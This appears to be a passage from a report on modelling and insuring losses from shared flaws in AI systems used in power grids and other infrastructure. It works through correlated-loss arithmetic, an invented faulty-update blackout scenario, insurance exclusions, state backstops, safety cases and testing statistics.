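| Vulnerability | Damage at each wind speed | Hours of lost work, depending on backups |
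| Typical policy terms | Deductible and limit | Waiting period and limit |

CyberCube builds its events from an attacker, a method, a shared technology and the resulting harm. Moody's *Exploring Cyber Accumulation Risk* (2024) describes simulating an attack as a chain of steps, from the intruder's first access, to the encryption or destruction of data, to the victim's lost income.

Suppose 300 of an insurer's 1,000 corporate customers depend on one cloud company. Each loses $50,000 for every hour the cloud is down, and their policies cover only losses after the first eight hours. A 12-hour outage costs the insurer $60 million, because it pays 300 companies for four hours each. A 20-hour outage is only two-thirds longer but costs three times as much, $180 million, because the insurer pays each company for 12 hours.

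The result also depends on finding indirect customers. If another 200 companies use software that runs on the same cloud, the 12-hour outage costs $100 million. CyberCube calls the cloud company a single point of failure, and notes in *Building Blocks of a Catastrophe Scenario* that such a company doesn't have to be one of the insurer's own customers.

An insurer can try to reduce this danger by spreading its business across suppliers as well as industries, company sizes and countries. CyberCube's *Reducing Cyber Catastrophe Risk* measures how much each kind of spreading helps, including at the one-in-200-year loss. In *Cyber is uncertain, probabilistic, and chaotic*, Moody's doubts that an insurer can diversify meaningfully just by cataloguing its customers' technology, even thoroughly.

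### When one flaw hits every operator

Suppose 1,000 infrastructure operators use AI, and each has a 1% chance every year of losing $10 million because of an error. On average, ten of them have a loss each year, so the expected annual total is $100 million. If the losses are independent, the one-in-200-year total is about $190 million, less than twice the expected total.

But suppose half of each operator's risk comes from one flaw in a model they all use. Each year there is a 0.5% chance that the flaw causes a loss for every operator, and each operator also has a separate 0.5% chance of a loss.

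| | Independent losses | Half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | $100 million | $99.75 million |
| One-in-100-year loss | $180 million | $120 million |
| One-in-200-year loss | $190 million | $10 billion |

The expected loss barely changes, but there is now a 0.5% yearly chance of losing $10 billion. The one-in-100-year loss falls because operators have half as many losses in years when the shared flaw doesn't appear. A reviewer who checked only the average and the one-in-100-year loss would conclude the shared model was slightly safer.

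An insurer that relied on past claims would probably make the same mistake. There is a 90% chance that the flaw doesn't appear in 20 years, and in that case losses would average about $50 million a year. A price based on those claims would be half of what the insurer needed to charge.

If only a tenth of each operator's risk is shared, the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss is 0.1%, and the one-in-200-year loss is again about $180 million. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital for a one-in-200-year loss, so an insurer could meet this standard without holding enough to cover the $10 billion loss.

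Nobody knows how much of the failure risk is shared among AI systems in infrastructure, but language models make some of the same mistakes on exam questions, which suggests that some of it is. Global Reinsurance reports that Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, points out that current evaluations of AI models don't test whether failures would be correlated across insured companies.

### How a few huge losses dominate the average

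In the example every operator loses $10 million, but real losses vary, and sometimes a few huge ones account for most of the total. Statisticians often describe such heavy tails with a Pareto distribution. If *m* is the smallest possible loss, the probability that a loss exceeds *x* is (*m*/*x*)^*a*, where a lower exponent *a* means a heavier tail. When *a* is above 1, the mean loss is

*m* × *a*/(*a* − 1)

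If losses follow a power law and the smallest loss is $1 million, lowering the tail exponent from 1.2 to 1.1 raises the mean loss from $6 million to $11 million. At an exponent of 1 or below, the mean is infinite unless something caps the losses. Blackout sizes in western North America had an exponent close to 1, although the size of the grid caps them.

Typical losses are similar under both exponents. Half of all losses are below $1.78 million with an exponent of 1.2 and below $1.88 million with an exponent of 1.1. The standard error of an estimated exponent is roughly *a*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of losses in the record. An analyst would therefore need almost 600 losses to tell 1.2 from 1.1 with reasonable confidence, and no public record of AI failures in infrastructure has nearly that many.

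A policy limit protects the insurer from much of this uncertainty. If the insurer pays at most $100 million per loss, its average payment is $4.0 million with an exponent of 1.2 and $4.7 million with 1.1. Someone else still has to bear the part of any loss above the limit.

### Little history and changing models

Cyber modellers have much less data to work with than hurricane modellers, who have more than a century of storm records. CyberCube had documented over 100 events in six years that could have become catastrophes, according to InsuranceERM (2023). Only seven cost insurers at least 1% of their cyber premiums, and only the NotPetya attack of 2017 cost at least 10%.

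No comparable list exists for AI decisions in infrastructure. By the rule of thumb used for the battery rollout (3 divided by the length of the record in years), it would take 600 years without a disaster to show from the record alone that the yearly chance of one is below 0.5%.

A flaw that affects every operator of an AI won't appear sooner just because more operators use it. If 1,000 operators use the same AI for a year, they gain 1,000 years of combined experience with errors that strike each one separately, but only one year of experience with a flaw that strikes them all.

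Even that year may be hard to get, because an AI supplier may replace its model several times a year, whereas the physics of hurricanes stays the same every season. If a version lasts four months, its 1,000 operators have only four months of evidence about a shared flaw. Performance can also decline when the model stays the same but the world changes. Laux and colleagues call this model drift and include it among the sources of AI losses.

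An insurer could treat successive versions as one system to get a longer record. This is reasonable if most flaws carry over from one version to the next, but an update can introduce a flaw that causes a disaster.

### Unknown uses and losses to outsiders

Missing data is a common problem in storm models. If an insurer doesn't know a building's age, the model can use a typical age for the area, though this makes the estimate more uncertain. The substitute may be good enough, because buildings in an area often resemble each other. A general-purpose language model has no typical use that could fill a gap in the data in the same way.

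Suppose an insurer knows that 1,000 companies use a certain AI model, but not what they use it for. A failure costs $10 million at each company that lets the model control equipment and almost nothing at the others. The total loss is $500 million if 5% of the companies do this and $2 billion if 20% do, and the insurer can't tell from its list of companies which is the case.

The list also omits everyone else who could lose money. Suppose an AI error causes a blackout that costs the power company $20 million in repairs and lost sales, and costs each of its million customers $100. The customers, who did not buy the AI, lose $100 million in total. A model that covered only the power company would include one sixth of the combined loss.

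Insured losses understate the cost of natural disasters. Verisk estimates that insurance covers about 38% of the economic cost worldwide. The March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar cost about $12 billion, of which insurers covered less than $100 million. An official deciding whether an AI system may run a grid should therefore ask for an estimate of the total economic loss, including uninsured losses.

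### No boundary in space or time

Insurers protect themselves against storms by covering several parts of the world, because different regions rarely have their worst years at the same time. In Verisk's figures, the one-in-250-year losses of its five regions add up to $918 billion, but the one-in-250-year loss for the whole world is only $606 billion, about a third less.

A faulty AI update could reach every region within the same hour, which would remove much of this benefit. Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, reports Gallagher Re's similar warning that AI failures lack the clear boundaries in space and time that natural disasters have. Swiss Re Institute's *AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape* (2026) also counts growing reliance on a few cloud and AI companies as an accumulation risk.

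But geography still affects the damage. If a demand forecast goes wrong only above 40 °C, it won't cause blackouts in Texas and southern Australia in the same week, because their summers are half a year apart. A useful model therefore needs to map both shared suppliers and weather.

The time limit used to define an event can change how much an insurer recovers from reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Reinsurance contracts for storms often count all losses within a fixed period, such as 72 hours, as one event. Suppose a bad forecast causes 40 losses of $5 million each over six months, for a total of $200 million, and the reinsurer pays whatever exceeds $100 million per event. The reinsurer pays $100 million if the losses count as one event and nothing if they count as 40.

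### Feedback between failures

A basic storm model calculates the damage to each building separately and adds up the results. Sometimes one building damages another, as when a loose roof tile breaks a neighbour's window and lets the wind in. The Actuary gives this as a reason why the same wind can cause different amounts of damage, and modellers allow for it by using a wider range of damage around the average.

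Catastrophe models also allow for feedback through prices. After a disaster, builders and materials are scarce, so repairs cost more. Verisk calls this demand surge and estimates that it adds about 10% to average annual losses worldwide. For a one-in-100-year tropical cyclone in the United States, it could add 23%. Modellers can estimate the effect because they have seen many cities rebuild after disasters.

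In a power grid, the failures triggered by an initial failure can do more harm than the initial failure itself. Suppose all failures cost the same. In the branching model of cascades, if each failure triggers 0.5 others on average, counting only the initial failures gives half the true loss. If each triggers 0.9 others, it gives a tenth. A fixed surcharge of 10% or 20% can't correct an error that varies this much.

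People's reactions can add to the loss. After one accident, every operator that uses the same AI may switch it off on the same day and look for trained staff from the same contractor.

### The modellers' reply

Modellers can answer most of these criticisms by pointing out that they have worked with sparse data before. The earthquake record is too short to use alone for predicting losses, so they add geology and engineering. In cyber risk, Moody's argues that insurers should estimate probabilities as they do for other catastrophes instead of falling back on a few scenarios. Modellers can also learn from near misses, since the 93 or more events that cost insurers little still showed how attacks spread and how people stopped them. Tom Johansmeyer, a cyber insurance researcher at the University of Kent, notes in *How Cyber Model Vendors See Their Role* that model developers have had little opportunity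 to give their side.

Hurricane Andrew supports this reply less than it seems to, because AIR Worldwide produced its estimate after the storm had struck, when the path and wind speeds were known. The estimate's success tested the exposure and damage parts of the model well, but it did not test how well the model predicts the frequency of such storms, and frequency is the hardest part to estimate for a shared AI flaw.

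The reply is more convincing where physics can be used in place of past experience. The Actuary contrasts the equations of motion that govern a hurricane with the "equations of notion" that govern what people think and do. AI in a power grid involves both physics and human behaviour. Engineers can calculate how power would flow in a blackout that has never happened, but they have no similar equations for how an attacker, a frightened trader or an operator who distrusts the AI would behave.

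AI modellers can run the AI system itself through thousands of invented emergencies, an advantage hurricane modellers lack. The Grid2Op tests of faulty sensors are an early example. Such tests can help estimate the damage from a given emergency, but not how often it will happen.

Some modellers have also doubted whether AI belongs in a catastrophe model. In 2025 a team from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter consulted two modelling companies, CyberCube and Cyence. Both thought AI would make existing attacks more frequent and severe, but neither yet considered it a single point of failure, because too few companies depended on it for enough of their income, according to Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*. By 2026 Laux and colleagues at CyberCube were treating AI as a single point of failure. The change is understandable given how quickly companies adopted AI,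 but it means a model can start to miss an important exposure within about a year.

Another argument, which Actuarial Review attributes to Johansmeyer, is that much of the harm from a cyber event is reversible, which limits the possible loss. For example, a company can restore its files from a backup. This argument is weaker for infrastructure, because a burnt-out transformer has to be replaced, and replacing a large one can take more than a year.

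Loss estimates can remain rough even after an event. An outage at a major technology company in November 2025 cost between $5 billion and $15 billion, according to industry figures in Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. The outage is evidence that many companies share the same suppliers, but it doesn't show how often an AI system will make a disastrous decision.

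More data would help with some of the gaps much more than others:

| Gap | What more data could do |
|---|---|
| Little loss history | Establish the rate of ordinary errors within a few years, but not the rate of a rare shared flaw |
| Changing models | Show which flaws persist, if operators run the same tests on every version |
| Unknown uses | Close most of the gap, if companies report what the AI may control and keep the report up to date |
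| No geographic boundary | Identify shared suppliers, without making the operators any less dependent on them |
| Feedback between failures | Improve estimates of physical cascades, but much less so of how people and AI systems will react |
| Losses to outsiders | Close most of the gap, through surveys of what outages cost customers |

An owner or regulator can make some decisions without knowing the probability of a shared flaw. Suppose the 1,000 operators split equally among four AI suppliers, and each supplier's model has its own 0.5% yearly chance of a flaw. The chance of at least one flaw rises to about 2% a year, and the expected loss stays the same. But a single flaw now costs $2.5 billion instead of $10 billion, whatever its probability. This benefit disappears if all four models have the same flaw.

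## Estimating losses from scenarios, and who would bear them

An owner can describe in detail one failure caused by a shared flaw in an AI system and work out what it would cost, even if no one can defend a yearly probability for it. Insurers call this a scenario. It shows who would lose money and which assumptions make the loss large but, unlike an exceedance curve, not how often the loss will happen.

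### A faulty update to a dispatch tool

To build a scenario, an analyst chooses a trigger, then works out who shares the faulty component, which services stop, for how long, and what it takes to recover. Each step needs a low and a high assumption, written down so that a critic can replace them.

In this invented example, six electricity companies, each with a million customers, use the same AI tool to decide how much power each station generates (dispatch). The night before a very hot day, the tool's supplier sends out an update with a misplaced decimal point in the demand forecast. The tool schedules too few power stations, and operators have to cut off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running.

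| Assumption | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that installed the update | 2 | 6 |
| Share of their customers who lose power | 10% | 50% |
| Length of the power cut | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Average demand per customer | 2 kilowatts | 2 kilowatts |
| Cost to customers of each kilowatt-hour not supplied | $10 | $30 |
| Damaged equipment, per company | None | $60 million |
| Time without the tool afterwards | 10 days | 100 days |

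In the high case, 3 million customers lose power, and their losses come to

3,000,000 × 24 × 2 × $30 = $4.32 billion

Each company also spends an extra $200,000 a day while it works without the tool, because it has to run more expensive power stations.

| Loss | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | $16 million | $4,320 million |
| Damaged equipment | None | $360 million |
| Working without the tool | $4 million | $120 million |
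| Total | $20 million | $4,800 million |

The high total is 240 times the low one. Each assumption behind the customers' losses differs by at most a factor of six between the two cases, but together the differences multiply to 270 (3 × 5 × 6 × 3). The length of the power cut matters most. Changing it alone from 4 to 24 hours in the low case raises the customers' losses from $16 million to $96 million, so the companies should examine closely how quickly they could dispatch power without the tool.

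The high case is severe but not far-fetched, since parts of Spain were without power for up to 16 hours in 2025. Its high assumptions would also tend to occur together, because restoring power usually takes longer when a blackout affects more people.

The range can support a decision even without a probability. The tool saves the six companies $438 million a year ($200,000 × 365 × 6). On average, that outweighs the $4.8 billion loss in the high case if the yearly chance of that case is below about 9%. A reviewer may be confident that the chance is below 9% without knowing whether it is 2% or 0.1%. However, the calculation leaves out deaths, which a day without power in a heatwave would probably cause. People may also reasonably refuse to risk a rare disaster for a steady saving.

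### Two older scenarios from Lloyd's

Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, has published two well-known scenarios with the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, both involving human attackers rather than faulty AI. In *Business Blackout* (2015), malware damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States, and 93 million people lose power. The study estimated the economic loss at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in its most extreme version. Insurers would pay $21 billion (about 9%) of the loss in the basic version and $71 billion (about 7%) in the extreme one.

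The second scenario, from 2023, is a hypothetical attack on a major payment system. The researchers estimate that the world would lose $3.5 trillion in economic output over five years. This is an average of three versions of the scenario, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. Readers who doubt these weights can instead use the range, from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion.

An owner can use these studies' method of tracing a failure through the economy, but their loss totals don't apply to an AI error. The blackout study assumes damaged generators, which take a long time to repair. A bad dispatch schedule might leave all the equipment intact, so power could return the same evening.

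### AI loss scenarios published in 2026

CyberCube's paper, by Laux and colleagues, sorts AI losses into six families:

1. Legal exposure from the way a company built its AI, such as training it on pirated books
2. Wrong output that a person then acts on
3. Wrong decisions that the AI carries out itself
4. Physical harm, including misdirected critical infrastructure
5. Criminals' use of AI, and attacks on AI systems
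6. Failure or withdrawal of a model or another part of the AI supply chain, as with Fable 5

The faulty dispatch update belongs mainly in the fourth family. The second and third families differ in whether a person decides what to do with the output, so if a bank removes an approval step, the same error moves from one family to the other, and perhaps from one insurance policy to another. The paper gives real incidents for each family and ends with a blank grid where insurers can mark how each type of policy would respond. It is a good checklist for finding missing scenarios, but it gives no probabilities or modelled losses.

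In November, the business insurer Allianz Commercial (2026) published a report on AI loss scenarios that uses four categories, which IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) describes. In a direct loss, the AI's error is the main cause. In a related loss, AI is part of a wider dispute, as when shareholders sue a company for exaggerating what its AI can do. In an accelerated loss, AI helps a criminal. A dependency loss starts with something else, such as a storm, and costs more because the organisation can't manage without its AI. Infrastructure owners could easily overlook dependency losses, because the AI makes no mistake. If a storm cut the dispatch tool's connection and nobody remembered how to schedule power stations by hand, the extra hours of blackout would be a dependency loss.

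Allianz Commercial estimates that the AI cases it is tracking could cost the insurance industry around $100 million. These cases include vehicle accidents blamed on defective AI safety systems. By comparison, the almost 8,000 business interruption claims it analysed from the past five years were worth nearly €7 billion. Allianz Commercial believes the confirmed AI losses are only a small part of the total, because investigators often can't prove that AI played a part. That is plausible, but according to dpa-AFX's *Allianz*, a German news report on the study, the true size of AI losses is unknown.

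Gallagher Re's *Smart systems, blind spots* (2026) relies on lawsuits and case studies, and finds that responsibility increasingly falls on the organisations that use AI, not on the vendors. Lawsuits are good evidence of who ends up paying, but they cover only past failures, so they are a poor guide to how large a disaster could be. According to The Royal Gazette's *insurers struggling to keep up with spread of AI risks*, Gallagher Re produced the paper with Testudo, which provides AI insurance.

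The Lloyd's Market Association (2026) instead surveyed underwriters, who decide what insurers cover and at what price. Its 65 scenarios include the failure of an AI-assisted energy distribution system and an AI that misses a tree growing near a power line. It dropped another scenario, in which an AI malfunction causes a power outage. The survey received 144 responses, enough to analyse only four scenarios, none of them about electricity.

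The closest of the four is a computer system that goes down because its AI malfunctions. Underwriters rated it 3.42 out of 5 for plausibility and 2.87 for size of loss, and the Lloyd's Market Association multiplied the two for an overall score. That method suits ordinary losses better than disasters, because a very likely small loss (5 × 1) gets the same score as a very unlikely one that uses up the whole policy (1 × 5). The association stresses that the answers are opinions, not claims data.

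### The CrowdStrike outage as a check

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is the best real event to compare these scenarios with, because one faulty update stopped computers at thousands of unrelated organisations. Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and sells insurance against outages, estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. It expected insurance to cover 10 to 20% of this, or about $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. CyberCube estimated the cost to cyber insurers worldwide at $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion, and Guy Carpenter at $0.3 billion to $1 billion.

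All three firms work in cyber insurance and published their figures within weeks, before insurers had settled the claims. The estimates also cover different groups. Parametrix left out smaller and foreign companies, as well as the passengers and patients who lost time, so its $5.4 billion is not the total cost of the outage.

Insurers' share was small partly because many cyber policies pay only for losses after the first 8 to 12 hours of an outage, and many companies had recovered by then. But recovery times varied widely even within one industry. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its loss at $500 million, while other large American airlines recovered much sooner. The dispatch scenario would be more realistic if each of the six companies had its own recovery time.

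### Gartner's forecast for 2028

In February 2026 the consulting company Gartner predicted that misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. IT Brief Australia's *Gartner warns misconfigured AI could halt G20 power* (2026) describes Gartner's example, in which a model misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and cuts off whole regions unnecessarily. The example would make a sensible trigger for a scenario. The forecast is almost worthless as evidence of how likely such a shutdown is, because Gartner issued it in a press release without fully disclosing a method, as CybersecAsia points out.

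If "by 2028" means the end of that year, Gartner's forecast covers about 55 country-years across the G20's 19 individual countries. A 50% chance of at least one shutdown would then mean a yearly chance of just over 1% per country, while a 90% chance would mean about 4%. An owner shouldn't use either yearly figure in a loss estimate, because the forecast as reported doesn't give a probability, a minimum length for a shutdown or a way to tell whether AI caused it.

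Nearly all the published loss estimates come from companies that sell, arrange or model insurance. Gartner sells advice on these risks, and the Cambridge researchers, though academics, worked with Lloyd's. The most independent figures are counts of incidents rather than estimates in dollars. For example, the MIT AI Risk Initiative recorded 179 AI incidents in 2023 and 453 in 2025, but these totals cover many kinds of harm and depend on what people report.

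### Which insurance policies would respond

Several policies could pay for part of the dispatch failure, and each has a likely obstacle:

| Policy | What it could pay for | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity company's property policy | Damaged equipment | Exclusion for damage caused by software |
| Electricity company's cyber policy | Its lost income and extra costs | Cover only for attacks, or a long waiting period |
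| Electricity company's liability policy | Claims from people the blackout injured | AI exclusion |
| Directors' liability policy | Lawsuits by shareholders | AI exclusion |
| Supplier's professional liability policy | Claims by the electricity companies | The contract limits what they can claim |
| Customers' business interruption policies | Lost income | Waiting period, or cover only for damage to their own building |

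Laux and colleagues warn that a company may be uninsured when its AI harms only the company itself. Many policies neither explicitly include nor exclude AI, which insurers call silent cover. A company may believe it is insured until the insurer disputes its claim. A July 2026 report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent and unpriced. AIUC sells AI insurance, so it benefits if companies worry about this.

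The estimate comes from *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study by the American think tank CSIS. The study recommends that licensed organisations verify AI systems. Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored the study, developed that idea.

Unclear wording in insurance policies can delay payment for years, which is too long for an electricity company that needs new transformers. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over about $1.4 billion because the policies excluded acts of war. They settled in January 2024.

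### The AI exclusions of 2026

In 2026 many American insurers prepared to explicitly exclude AI from policies that had not mentioned it. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies on 1 January. More than 60 insurers applied to state regulators to use AI exclusions, and the regulators approved over 80% of the requests, according to press reports that CSIS cites.

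The insurer AIG obtained permission for its exclusion but has said it has no current plans to apply it. The wording of exclusions also varies. An exclusion for generative AI might not affect a dispatch tool that only forecasts demand, whereas W.R. Berkley's applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under Berkley's wording, an electricity company could lose its cover simply because an injured customer's lawsuit alleges that it used AI. Berkley has applied such exclusions to policies for directors, professional errors and the managers of pension plans, according to Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan of the law firm Slaughter and May. In July the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents too.

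*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), published by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, includes a table comparing 14 AI risks with eight types of policy. CSIS counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, 9 as limited and 13 as available. Each combination has the same weight in the table, however large the losses. The available cover includes injuries and physical damage from defective AI, which product and general liability policies still cover, at least for now, and which matter a great deal for infrastructure. The paper also found that generative AI fails three of nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable, partly because of the shared flaws and unknown uses that also cause problems for catastrophe models.

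Specialist AI insurance exists, but its limits are low for infrastructure. AIUC covers up to $50 million per customer, and Armilla AI up to $25 million. Six policies of $50 million would cover about 6% of the loss in the high case. Munich Re also offers a policy that pays when an AI's accuracy falls below an agreed level. This avoids a long argument over the cause, but the insurer and customer must agree beforehand how to measure accuracy.

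### Who pays after the faulty update

Suppose each electricity company has a property policy that covers equipment damage above $10 million. Businesses suffer half of the customers' losses, and a fifth of those losses fall on businesses whose insurance pays after the first 12 hours without power. Customers have no claim against the electricity companies, and the supplier's contract limits its liability to a year's fees, or $1 million per company.

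| Who pays | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity companies' insurers | Nothing | $300 million |
| Customers' insurers | Nothing | $216 million |
| Supplier of the tool | $2 million | $6 million |
| Electricity companies | $2 million | $174 million |
| Customers | $16 million | $4,104 million |

Insurers pay about 11% of the high total, which is close to their share in the Lloyd's blackout study and within Parametrix's range for CrowdStrike. Customers bear most of the loss in both cases, although they didn't choose the tool. They may also pay some of the companies' share if regulators allow higher electricity prices. The state would pay for emergency services and perhaps for compensation.

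The limit on the supplier's liability is realistic. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS reports that other model developers offer similar terms. After Delta threatened to sue CrowdStrike over its $500 million loss, CrowdStrike's lawyers argued that the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions.

If property insurers also excluded AI, $300 million of the losses would shift from the insurers to the electricity companies, raising the companies' share from $174 million to $474 million.

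The table also shows why an electricity company's own accounts are a poor guide to whether the tool should be in service. The tool saves each company $73 million a year, and the high case costs each of them $29 million after insurance. Before any fines or rise in premiums, a company would still gain financially from the tool even if the disaster happened every year.

### Whether the state should cover the largest losses

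Governments have sometimes agreed to pay for disasters above a certain size so that private insurers would cover the rest. The United States did this for nuclear accidents in 1957 and for terrorism in 2002. Britain set up a terrorism insurance pool called Pool Re in 1993, after bombings in London had driven reinsurers out of the market.

CSIS makes a similar case for AI. If a public backstop covered some losses from a flaw in a widely used model, insurers might cover losses that they now exclude. A government might have to pay after a disaster anyway, and if it agreed to the backstop in advance, it could charge for it and set safety conditions.

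The main objection to a state backstop is that people take less care when someone else pays. The AIUC report warns that the American terrorism insurance scheme works as a subsidy in practice, and cites evidence that it has weakened the incentive to prevent losses. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two American insurance law scholars, doubt that fears about insuring AI are justified, and expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyber risk. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. But even a backstop that never pays out could lead insurers to check their customers less carefully, because they would know that the state will cover the worst losses.

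The dispatch example shows how large this effect might be. Suppose a staged rollout would cost $10 million a year and cut the yearly chance of the high case from 1% to 0.5%. It would prevent an average of $24 million in losses a year (0.005 × $4.8 billion), more than twice its cost. But the electricity companies, their supplier and all the insurers together would save only about $3.5 million of that, too little to justify paying for the rollout even without a backstop. If the state took over half of the insurers' losses, the combined saving would fall to about $2.2 million.

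In this case, a backstop would weaken an incentive that was already too weak. Regulators could do more for safety by requiring staged rollouts or by making the supplier liable for more than a year's fees. Relying on insurers to enforce good practice is less promising. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied cyber insurance, found that insurers competed on price and rarely made their customers more secure.

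To preserve some incentive, CSIS prefers the structure of the nuclear scheme. Each operator buys private insurance, the whole industry contributes to a second layer after an accident, and the government pays only for losses above that. The AIUC report suggests about $500 million of private cover for AI, followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions. If the $500 million were the limit for a whole event, insurers would pay $500 million of the $516 million they owe in the high case, and the fund would pay the rest. Customers would still bear their $4.1 billion of uninsured losses, unless the law gave them a claim against the electricity companies or the supplier.

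The nuclear comparison is imperfect because the United States has only about a hundred reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, while thousands of companies in every industry use the same AI models. A scheme limited to power grids, payment systems and transport would be closer to the nuclear one, since regulators already know who the operators are. Lawmakers would still have to define in advance what counts as an AI disaster. If the faulty update arrived during a heatwave that would have caused some power cuts anyway, insurers and the government could spend years arguing over how much of the loss the AI caused.

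## Judging whether the system is safe enough: standards, laws and safety evidence

Customers would bear most of the loss from the faulty dispatch update, but the electricity companies decide whether to use the tool. A regulator can reduce this mismatch by requiring evidence that a system is safe, both before it enters service and while it is in use. A common way to present this evidence is a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

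British offshore companies have had to write safety cases since the 1990s, after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. The public inquiry wanted operators to explain why their own platforms were safe, because following general rules hadn't been enough. Few detailed rules for AI exist yet, which gives owners of AI systems another reason to write safety cases.

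### What a safety case contains

Take the company whose AI controls 30 batteries. A separate controller, which the AI can't alter, limits their combined swing in output to what the grid can absorb. The company's safety case might contain these entries:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | An AI error will cut off customers less than once in 100 years |
| Operating conditions | Air temperature between −10 °C and 38 °C, all frequency meters working, version 4.2 of the AI |
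| Hazards | All batteries discharge at once; they run empty before the evening peak; a meter gives a false reading |
| Evidence | Tests of the limiter, simulated outages and faulty readings, 125 days of operation without a harmful command |
| Remaining doubt | No data from days above 38 °C; the supplier won't disclose how it trained the AI |

The claim has to be specific enough for someone to prove it wrong. "The AI is reliable" is too vague, because the company could defend it after almost any accident.

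The safety evidence applies only within the specified operating conditions. If the company has tested the AI only up to 38 °C, it has to switch to the fallback on a hotter day, which may be when the grid most needs the batteries. The company could widen the range by testing the AI in simulated heatwaves, but it would then need evidence that the simulator is realistic.

Each hazard needs its own evidence. A good result in simulated outages doesn't show how the system handles false readings unless the testers also corrupted the readings. A named manager should accept the remaining doubt in writing and state what would reopen the safety case, such as the limiter blocking more than one command a month.

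A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying must be safe. People could make the same assumption about an AI that has worked well for a few summers. The company can reduce this risk by paying someone outside the project to look for reasons why the safety claim is false.

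### How much testing it takes

Suppose a system has a probability *p* of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect test, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

A system with a higher failure rate would have had at least a 95% chance of failing during the test. Statisticians therefore call 3/*n* a 95% upper bound, and it's the source of the rule of thumb used for the battery rollout. If each hour counts as a trial, the required test becomes very long:

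| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one unit | Where such a target appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 125 days | The battery AI, if a limiter backs it up |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | Weakest level in IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | Indicative EU figure for deaths involving self-driving vehicles |
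| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | Catastrophic failures of large aircraft |

A single failure during the test raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. The company would then need about 474,000 hours of testing, or 54 years, to rule out a rate of one failure per 100,000 hours.

Running 100 units at once cuts the 34 years to 125 days, though not for a flaw they all share.

The result also applies only to the conditions tested. If the temperature exceeds 40 °C for 20 hours a year, even 34 years of testing includes only about 684 such hours. A system could pass and still fail once in every 228 hours of extreme heat. That averages one failure every 11 years, each when the grid has the least capacity to spare.

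Simulation can supply 300,000 hours of heatwaves in a few days, and testers should use it for that. But the resulting bound on the failure rate applies only to heatwaves as the simulator models them. For instance, however long it runs, a simulator that can't reproduce rising voltage provides no evidence about a grid collapse like Spain's.

The company can avoid part of the problem by relying on the limiter as well as the AI. In 125 days of operation, it can show that the AI gives fewer than one harmful command per 1,000 hours. It can also test the limiter with 3,000 harmful commands, and if the limiter blocks them all, it probably misses fewer than one in 1,000. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, a harmful command gets through less than once in a million hours (about 114 years), which supports the claim in the safety case.

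The calculation is weakest in assuming that the failures are unrelated. If one harmful command in 100 comes from a faulty meter that also disables the limiter, the combined rate rises to about once in 91,000 hours, or roughly ten years. A reviewer's time is therefore better spent looking for shared parts than asking for another month of testing.

### How the standards and laws compare

No single standard or law covers all of this. They differ most in whom they bind and what they accept as evidence:

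| Standard or law | Whom it binds in late 2026 | What it requires | Evidence it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, on electronic safety systems | Companies whose regulator or customer demands it | A reliability target for each safety function, with stricter methods for higher targets | Hardware failure rates, design records, tests, independent assessment |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, on AI in safety functions | Nobody; guidance since 2024 | Nothing, but it describes suitable methods | Depends on the type of AI |
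| ISO/IEC 24029-2, on neural networks | Nobody; voluntary since 2023 | Formal checks of how outputs respond to changed inputs | Mathematical proof |
| AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards agency NIST | Nobody; voluntary since 2023 | A process for finding, measuring and managing risks | Whatever the organisation chooses |
| Joint principles for AI in operational technology | Nobody; voluntary since December 2025 | Tests in stages, human oversight, a way back to non-AI control | Test results and logs |
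| North American grid-reliability standards | Grid companies; in force | Planning for contingencies, trained operators, secure computers | Records that auditors inspect |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | EU financial firms; since January 2025 | Tests, incident reports, exit plans for suppliers | Test results, lists of contracts |
| UK rules for critical third parties | Suppliers that the Treasury designates; since January 2025 | Resilient services for financial firms | Self-assessments, exercises |
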